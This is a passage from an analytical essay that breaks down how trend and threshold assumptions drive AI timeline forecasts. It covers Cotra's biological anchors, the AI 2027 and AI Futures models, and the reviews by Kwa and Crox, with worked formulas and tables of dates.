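Kwa's 2049 date also comes from a steady trend, apparently with Lifland's settings for the other inputs. The largest visible difference between Lifland's settings and Kokotajlo's is the threshold. Lifland's is a horizon of about 125 years, and Kokotajlo's at the time was three years. The two are 5.4 doublings apart, and the later doublings are slow because the model assumes that growth in computing will slow down. The 2049 date therefore depends on both a steady trend and a very demanding threshold, but a sensitivity analysis that changes only the trend makes the date look like the result of the trend alone.

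### Why the trend might bend

The argument for a superexponential trend is that if AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point. That can't happen if the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, because a system that can do a century of work has few new skills left to learn.

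A comment on *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, a LessWrong post about the trend, suggests how this could happen. A long task consists of many subtasks, so the horizon depends on how the AI's success rate on each compares with a person's. If the person succeeds 99% of the time and the AI 98%, the AI's chance of finishing falls to half the person's after about 68 subtasks. At 98.5% it takes 137 subtasks to fall that far, and at 99% it never does. Steady improvement on the subtasks therefore makes the horizon rise sharply as the AI's rate nears the person's. The commenter thinks the remaining difficulty would be dividing the work into the right pieces.

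This explanation depends on defining the horizon by comparing AI with people. METR's horizon measures the AI's own success rate, and a horizon defined that way stays finite unless the AI can catch and repair nearly all its errors. The explanation is therefore a weaker reason to expect a bend on METR's chart than on one that compares AI with people.

METR's trend has run faster since 2024, but the data are inconclusive about whether this is the start of superexponential growth. Kokotajlo thinks it probably isn't, because progress also sped up on other benchmarks, including some that nobody expects to be superexponential. He thinks the more likely cause is that companies rapidly increased training by trial and error, which they can't keep doing at the same pace once it uses most of their training compute. In that case, the trend should fall back towards its long-run average. He still considers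 it plausible that the faster pace is an early sign of horizons growing to infinity.

Measurement error can also distort a trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction of a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so over two years of four-month doublings it changes the measured pace by only about 5%. But an error that inflates only the newest models' horizons can make a steady trend look as if it were accelerating.

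### titotal's critique and the revised model

In 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. He objected that the model's superexponential option had no empirical support, that its particular curve was arbitrary, and that the model as a whole had been validated very little against data. He also set out several different explanations that could fit the same record. A forecaster who can choose both the type of curve and its parameters can match the past and still get almost any future date, so a good fit to METR's data points is weak evidence for any particular curve.

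Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary, dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential trend, admitted that a graph they had circulated didn't represent a typical run of the model, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they argued that a model shouldn't be limited to what the data can confirm, because that would leave out factors they consider highly relevant, and they thought titotal's alternative curve was less plausible than theirs.

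Lifland put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%. With the time-horizon method's other inputs at their medians, the superexponential version gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the steady version gives one in September 2028. A twenty-month difference is modest for this kind of forecast, but it decided whether the scenario's title date looked expected or early. Another critic complained that the feature that mostly determined the median appeared only in a table, and one of the forecasters agreed that they might have highlighted it more.

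The curve wasn't the main reason the team later changed its mind. Its December 2025 model moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, with median inputs in both cases. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five years as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can fully automate coding | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the pace of time horizons | about 1 year |
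| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year |

Almost every item on the list concerns how fast progress happens rather than what a superhuman coder has to be able to do. The two-year item has two causes. The old model assumed, without the team noticing, that software improvements never get harder to find. It also gave much higher estimates of how much AI would speed up research on the way to the milestone, and the team attributes about half of that difference to a bug and the rest to its choice of interpolation method. This suggests that the trend half of a complicated model can also contain large errors that go unnoticed. Five years is more than the gap between a one-month and a ten-year threshold in the steady four-month version of the trend.

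### Which inputs move the newer models

In the AI Futures team's sensitivity analysis, three inputs most affect the date of the Automated Coder: how superexponential the horizon trend is, the current doubling time, and the horizon the milestone requires. By these labels, the first two belong to the trend and the third to the threshold. Inputs about research judgment mostly affect what happens after that milestone.

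Kwa's smaller model gives a similar answer. Its two most important inputs are β, which governs how fast software improvements get harder to find, and 1/v, which governs how slowly automation spreads. A β of 0.9, near the top of his range, delays his median date from 2032 to 2034. Delaying it to 2036 requires a 1/v above 3.6, also fairly near the top of its range. So 1/v, which determines how far away the threshold is, has the larger effect, by about two years.

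The relative importance of labour and compute barely affects Kwa's date because both grow quickly in his simulations. He names two key uncertainties. The first is how to measure algorithmic progress, which is a question about the trend. The second is the relationship between effective compute and the share of real tasks that AI can do, which is the threshold question.

When a member of the AI Futures team thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain. The model's range of dates is narrow because the ranges on its eight inputs are narrow, and it doesn't reflect uncertainty about factors the model leaves out.

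In Davidson's model, changing the threshold and updating the trends shift the forecast by roughly similar amounts. Lowering the centre of the requirement distribution by five orders of magnitude, from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, brought his median forward by nine years. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the trends with a few years of new data on compute and algorithms, while keeping his other choices, moves the date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, which is about 7 to 13 years earlier.

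### Where trend and threshold can't be separated

All these comparisons assume that a forecaster can change the trend without changing the threshold. But after giving his dates for a steady trend, Kokotajlo adds that he isn't sure he should have kept his other inputs fixed, because a different trend would change what he takes a horizon to mean.

Under what he calls the natural interpretation, a model has a one-month horizon if it is better to hire a person for coding tasks much longer than a month and better to use the model for much shorter ones. Under that definition, a steady trend can't reach the point where the model is better at every length, so anyone who insists on a steady trend must mean something else by a horizon. The horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder changes with the meaning.

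Suppose a forecaster assumes that each doubling is 10% faster than the last and requires a horizon of a hundred years. In the earlier table, the wait is 2.7 years. Switching to a steady trend and keeping the hundred years makes it 5.3 years. But this forecaster might now decide that an AI with a one-year horizon, on the new meaning, could replace the coding staff, which makes the wait 3.1 years. A sensitivity analysis that changed only the trend would show a delay of 2.6 years, but the forecaster's own estimate would move by less than five months.

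When the two judgments are correlated like this, the variance formula needs a third term. In the example with a gap of 11, the threshold and the trend contribute about four years each. If forecasters who expect slower growth also tend to set lower thresholds, with a correlation of one half, the errors partly offset each other and the total standard deviation falls from six years to 4.3. If they instead set higher thresholds, as a general sceptic might, the standard deviation rises to about 7.4 years. This change in variance comes from the relation between the judgments, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

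The division also depends on which quantity one calls the trend. In the AI Futures Model, the required horizon, the present doubling time and the speed-up in doublings together determine the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. One user raised the input for how each doubling compares with the last to 0.99 and got a date of January 2040. Raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead gave December 2039. Both changes alter the trend on a chart of time horizons, but on a chart of effective compute they raise the threshold and leave the trend unchanged.

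For the same reason, evidence about one half can bear on the other. Kwa argued, in discussing his model, that what researchers know about AI's current contribution is a reason to give dates as late as 2049 less weight, though not to dismiss them. Suppose AI did at most 20% of AI research work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, a figure he took from the AI Futures team's estimate of the speed-up. If the share follows his logistic curve, it reaches 95% when horizons are about 14 years long, much shorter than the 125 years in Lifland's settings.

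The AI Futures team replied that there is very little evidence about the current speed-up or the curve it follows. The team's website showed an outdated estimate of 1.6 times as many engineers, when the intended figure was 1.8. Kwa agreed that better data were needed and hoped to have them within months.

Some of the spread in published forecasts comes from neither the trend nor the threshold. Lifland's version of the model gives a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which he moves to mid-2032 to account for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. He also moves the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He added those 23 years by judgment, after the simulations had varied both the trend and the threshold.

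## What the years since 2020 show about the 2020 forecast

All the spread in Cotra's main forecast came from the threshold, but the forecast can also be wrong because the trends differed from what she assumed. The only error anyone has been able to measure so far is in the trends.

Cotra's date of 2050 is still 24 years away, so it can't yet be wrong in the ordinary sense, but opinion has changed. In his February 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median. Explaining why people now expect AGI about twenty years sooner than she did would not show that they are right.

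### Growth as assumed and as measured

Alexander's figures come from John Crox, who checked the assumptions in Davidson's model against Epoch AI's data. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) gives somewhat different totals from Alexander's. Both sets appear below as yearly growth factors. The assumed figures for physical compute are each total divided by the algorithmic gain.

| | Assumed, in Alexander's essay | Measured, in Alexander's essay | Assumed, in Crox's review | Measured, in Crox's review |
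|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | about 12 |

The assumed totals probably differ because 3.6 applies to the fast scale-up that Cotra expected until about 2025, while 2.5 applies to the slower growth afterwards. Crox takes his 2.5 from the online version of Davidson's model.

Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in Alexander's figures but only a little over half in Crox's. Alexander credits Cotra and Davidson with coming close on spending and the price of computation, which is fair for the scale-up years but less so for the years after. Cotra forecast that spending in those later years would double every two years, or grow 1.4-fold a year, but it has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

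Neither forecaster allowed for training runs getting longer. In Epoch's figures, spending growth of 2.6-fold and a 35% yearly gain in computation per dollar multiply to 3.5, but Crox reports a headline figure of 4.6 for physical compute. Longer runs may explain part of the difference, though he found that the figure for computation per dollar depends on exactly which years one measures.

### One study of image classifiers

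Cotra took her figure for algorithms mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet had, which is a halving every 16 months. She also cited their finding that software improvements had halved the time needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware every 13 months for 21 years. Christiano told her that an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

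She then slowed these rates down. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, but not on the cost of training a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Gains would have to carry over from other tasks, perhaps several at once, such as vision and language. She settled on halving times of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her numbers.

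Alexander explains that the bias ran the other way. Later research found that the pace of algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between an easy task, where people have already found most of the efficiency gains, and a hard one. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, while pushing the frontier is hard. Either argument would have sounded reasonable before the data came in.

Cotra also limited algorithmic improvement by 2100 to a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor and a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor. At threefold a year, a thousandfold gain takes a little over six years, so language models would have reached the medium-horizon limit by about 2026. She could reply that she meant the limit for transformative tasks, and gains on language models may not carry over to them.

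The measured 3.0 is also uncertain. Crox mentions critics who think Epoch overestimates algorithmic progress because it counts savings on existing models that don't carry over to new, larger ones, and his most cautious scenario uses 1.5. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* suggests a much higher figure for the yearly fall in the resources needed to match a level an earlier model reached. One commenter thought 60 was too high for this kind of progress but 3 was too low. The right figure for Cotra's formula depends on whether training a transformative model is more like matching earlier models or surpassing them.

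### The formula at both rates

The basic formula shows how much the growth error matters by itself. The threshold stays at 10^34.8 FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's combined distribution, and GPT-3 in 2020 is again the starting point, so the gap is 11.3 orders of magnitude. At the assumed rate it takes about 20.3 years to close. At the measured rate it takes

$$\frac{34.8 - 23.5}{\log_{10} 10.7} = \frac{11.3}{1.029} \approx 11.0\ \text{years}$$

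| Growth rate corrected for | Yearly growth | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 2040 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7 | 2037 |
| Algorithms only | 8.3 | 2032 |
| Both | 10.7 | 2031 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress accounts for eight of the nine years, which fits Alexander's remark that fixing this one number would have brought the forecast very close to today's. Using Hernandez and Brown's rate without slowing it down would have helped much less, giving 2037. If the true rate is the 1.5 in Crox's cautious scenario, the date is 2035.

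The nine years are only part of the gap between Cotra's median and current opinion. The formula gives 2048 with her slower long-run growth rate of 2.5 and 2030 with Crox's measured rate of 12. On that comparison, the growth rate accounts for eighteen years, nearly all of the difference.

The later years of the calculation still depend on judgment, because the 2031 date is based on the measured pace lasting until then. Crox doubts that it will, since he thinks that by around 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation. He assumes that growth in physical compute will slow from about four-fold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s. He estimates that energy starts to limit a single training run at around 10^29 physical FLOP, and chip production and data at around 10^30.

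### Davidson's model on the new data

Alexander writes that when Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast was 2030, "which matches the current vibes". He omits that Crox also cut the threshold from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Without that cut, the new growth rates move the forecast only from 2040 to late 2034.

| Inputs changed in Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
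| Growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Threshold only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

How much of the change comes from the trend depends on which correction is made first. Correcting the growth rates first moves the forecast more than five years earlier, and lowering the threshold then moves it another six. Lowering the threshold first moves it eight years earlier, and correcting the growth rates then adds fewer than four. Crox says that the trend accounts for about half of the change, which is a fair average of the two results. His overall forecast of about 2030 is the mean of a central scenario (2027 or 2028), an aggressive one (2026) and a conservative one (2035).

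He found the lower threshold by working forwards from existing AI systems. He guessed that late-2024 systems such as OpenAI's o1 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, and estimated that training one took about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms as in the online model. Davidson had set the gap between 1% and 100% automation at six orders of magnitude, so a system at 2.5% would need a little over five more to reach 100%.

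Crox concedes that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. His evidence was METR's tests, in which the best models matched people working for about four hours on research-engineering tasks, and Epoch's interviews with researchers, who disagreed. As a rough check on a figure of 1%, he supposed that researchers would pay about $500 a month for AI tools, and thought that was probably too low. Kwa allowed a share of up to 20% for the same moment. In the conservative scenario, Crox lowers the share to 1%, widens Davidson's range to eight orders of magnitude, and gets a threshold of 10^35. His review therefore replaces a threshold guessed from biology with one guessed from how useful AI is now, which has the advantage that people can revise it every year.

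### Cotra's own revision

Cotra had revised her forecast long before Alexander wrote. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at 15%. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted when he shared the post in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

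She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and most of the important ones concern the threshold:

| Reason for the earlier date | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough, because better AI can then automate the rest of science | Threshold, by definition |
| The first transformative models needn't learn new skills as efficiently as people do | Threshold, by requirement |
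| Simply scaling up a language model to brain size deserves its own anchor | Threshold, by requirement |
| Profitable AI attracts more research money, and AI starts to help with the research | Trend |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Confidence that some anchor is enough |
| Progress on some benchmarks beat forecasters' predictions | Overall impression |
| Computation in 2020 was almost ten times cheaper than she had estimated | Starting level |

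Cotra explained the change of definition with an example. If the field were ten years away from AI that can do science, suddenly getting AI that made AI research ten times faster would leave it about one year away. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating every field, and she thought AI research could be learned with short horizons, since code gives quick feedback. The new language-model anchor has a horizon of about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor. This puts the language-model anchor's requirement near 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

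She didn't say how many of the ten years each reason accounted for. The last reason is the easiest to convert into years, because a tenfold error in the starting level shifts the forecast by two and a half years at her long-run growth rate. If the threshold accounts for the other seven and a half, it fell by about three orders of magnitude, to roughly 10^31.8, though this ignores the smaller considerations she thought pointed to later dates. With that threshold and the growth rate measured since, the formula gives 2028. The faster trend and the lower threshold are separate corrections, and accepting both gives an earlier date than the 2031 that Alexander's explanation implies.

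Her list doesn't include faster algorithmic progress, the change that matters most in Alexander's account. One commenter told her that newer data suggested algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year, not every two and a half. Others questioned the shape of her distribution, which gains almost four percentage points of probability a year between 2036 and 2040 but only one a year in the following decade. She answered that the boom in spending would be hard to sustain into the 2040s without transformative AI, so the chance of arrival in any given year would fall as spending growth slowed.

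She also acknowledged possible biases in both directions. People would think less of her earlier judgment if she changed her forecast a lot, which gave her a reason to move slowly, but most of her friends expected transformative AI soon, which might have pulled her toward earlier dates. Alexander guesses that her timelines are "probably even shorter now".

One commenter on Alexander's essay suspected that social pressure had settled the 2050 date in advance, and that Cotra would have offset a better estimate of algorithmic progress by changing something else. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose because she had only one relevant study to work from. The commenter pointed to her 2022 update, which moved the date earlier without simply raising that estimate. The update shows that the choice of threshold left her plenty of room to change the date, though it doesn't show that social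 pressure affected the original forecast.

### Whether the requirement was the real mistake

Alexander sees the history as encouraging for forecasters. Cotra was right that progress would follow compute and that compute would grow smoothly, but he thinks one badly estimated input spoiled her result. The critic who compared her anchors to an economist relying on the second coming disagrees, arguing that estimating how much compute AGI needs was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts have since attracted much more agreement, kept the structure of her model but used his own estimate of the compute required.

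Kokotajlo recalls that when Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he changed each input to the value he believed and got a median of about 2030. A sceptic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same spreadsheet can yield 2030 or 2050. He answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that intuition plays a central part. When a model's threshold is this uncertain, probably the most anyone can claim is that using the model improves their intuitions.

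The critic also thinks the smooth record of effective compute is misleading. GPT-5's training run was probably less than ten times the size of GPT-4's, whereas each earlier generation's was about a hundred times the size of the last, and much of the recent improvement came from letting models compute for longer while answering. Another commenter replied that longer computation soon costs more than hiring people, which limits its effect. If the critic is right, a forecaster could predict training compute perfectly and still misjudge when models will gain a given ability.

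David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific doubt about the threshold. Alexander quoted it in *Open Thread 422* and thought everyone might have missed it. Cotra's requirements are in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so they depend on how far those algorithms trailed the brain. She estimated the gap at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. She drew on, among other things, how far dialysis machines fall short of kidneys, how far solar panels outdo leaves, and how much computation a V100 chip does per watt. Most of these have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have led to much the same estimate twenty years earlier or later.

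Fast algorithmic progress makes this objection more serious. At three-fold a year, twenty years of progress amounts to 9.5 orders of magnitude, so one estimate can't fit both ends of that period. If Cotra's 2.5 describes the algorithms of 2025, those of 2020 were 2.4 orders of magnitude worse than she assumed. The threshold then rises by that amount, and the forecast date becomes more than two years later. If it describes the algorithms of 2015, the date becomes earlier by as much. The objection applies less to the amount of training data in her neural network anchors, which she took from the scaling results of the time.

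Those results also changed in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, not slightly more slowly as Cotra had assumed. A commenter on Cotra's update put the best ratio at about 30 tokens per parameter. Her example of a brain-sized model used about two, so the new ratio would raise its training requirement more than tenfold. Other commenters found it odd that a more efficient way to train models should make transformative AI look further off.

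Whether the finding raises or lowers the threshold depends on what is held fixed. If the model must have as many parameters as she assumed, it needs more training data, and the threshold rises. If it only has to reach a certain level of performance, a smaller model trained on more data will do, and the threshold falls. Neither the finding nor any measurement of the trend settles which of these applies.

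### What crossing a threshold can test

We can test a threshold only when the trend crosses it, because until then we would expect no transformative AI whether the requirement is 10^33 FLOP or 10^38.

A rerun that lands near current opinion therefore doesn't confirm the threshold it uses. The formula gives 2031 with a requirement of 10^34.8 and growth of 10.7-fold, but also with 10^29.6 and growth of 3.6-fold. Current opinion is also a set of forecasts, some by people who learned from Cotra's model and watched the same trends. These forecasts don't all concern the same event. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gives Kokotajlo's median as 2029 and Lifland's as the early 2030s, but both are for the full automation of coding.

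Faster growth does bring the tests forward. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median requirement, including the language-model anchor from 2022:

| Anchor | Requirement (FLOP) | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Brain-sized language model | 3 × 10^29 | 2031 | 2026 |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 2033 | 2027 |
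| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2051 | 2037 |

If the measured pace holds, compute will pass Cotra's short-horizon anchor next year and all of her anchors within about eleven years. Each anchor's requirement is the middle of a wide distribution, so passing it without getting transformative AI would make that anchor less likely but wouldn't rule it out. Today's effective compute is also uncertain. If algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year since 2020 instead of three-fold, effective compute is nearly two orders of magnitude lower than the table shows, and still too low to have tested the brain-sized language model.

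The arrival of transformative AI would be only a little more informative than its delay. If it arrived in 2028, that would show that about 10^31.7 FLOP was enough, and it would be strong evidence against the long-horizon and evolution anchors as minimum requirements. It would not show whether less would have been enough, or whether any of the reasoning from brains and genomes was sound.
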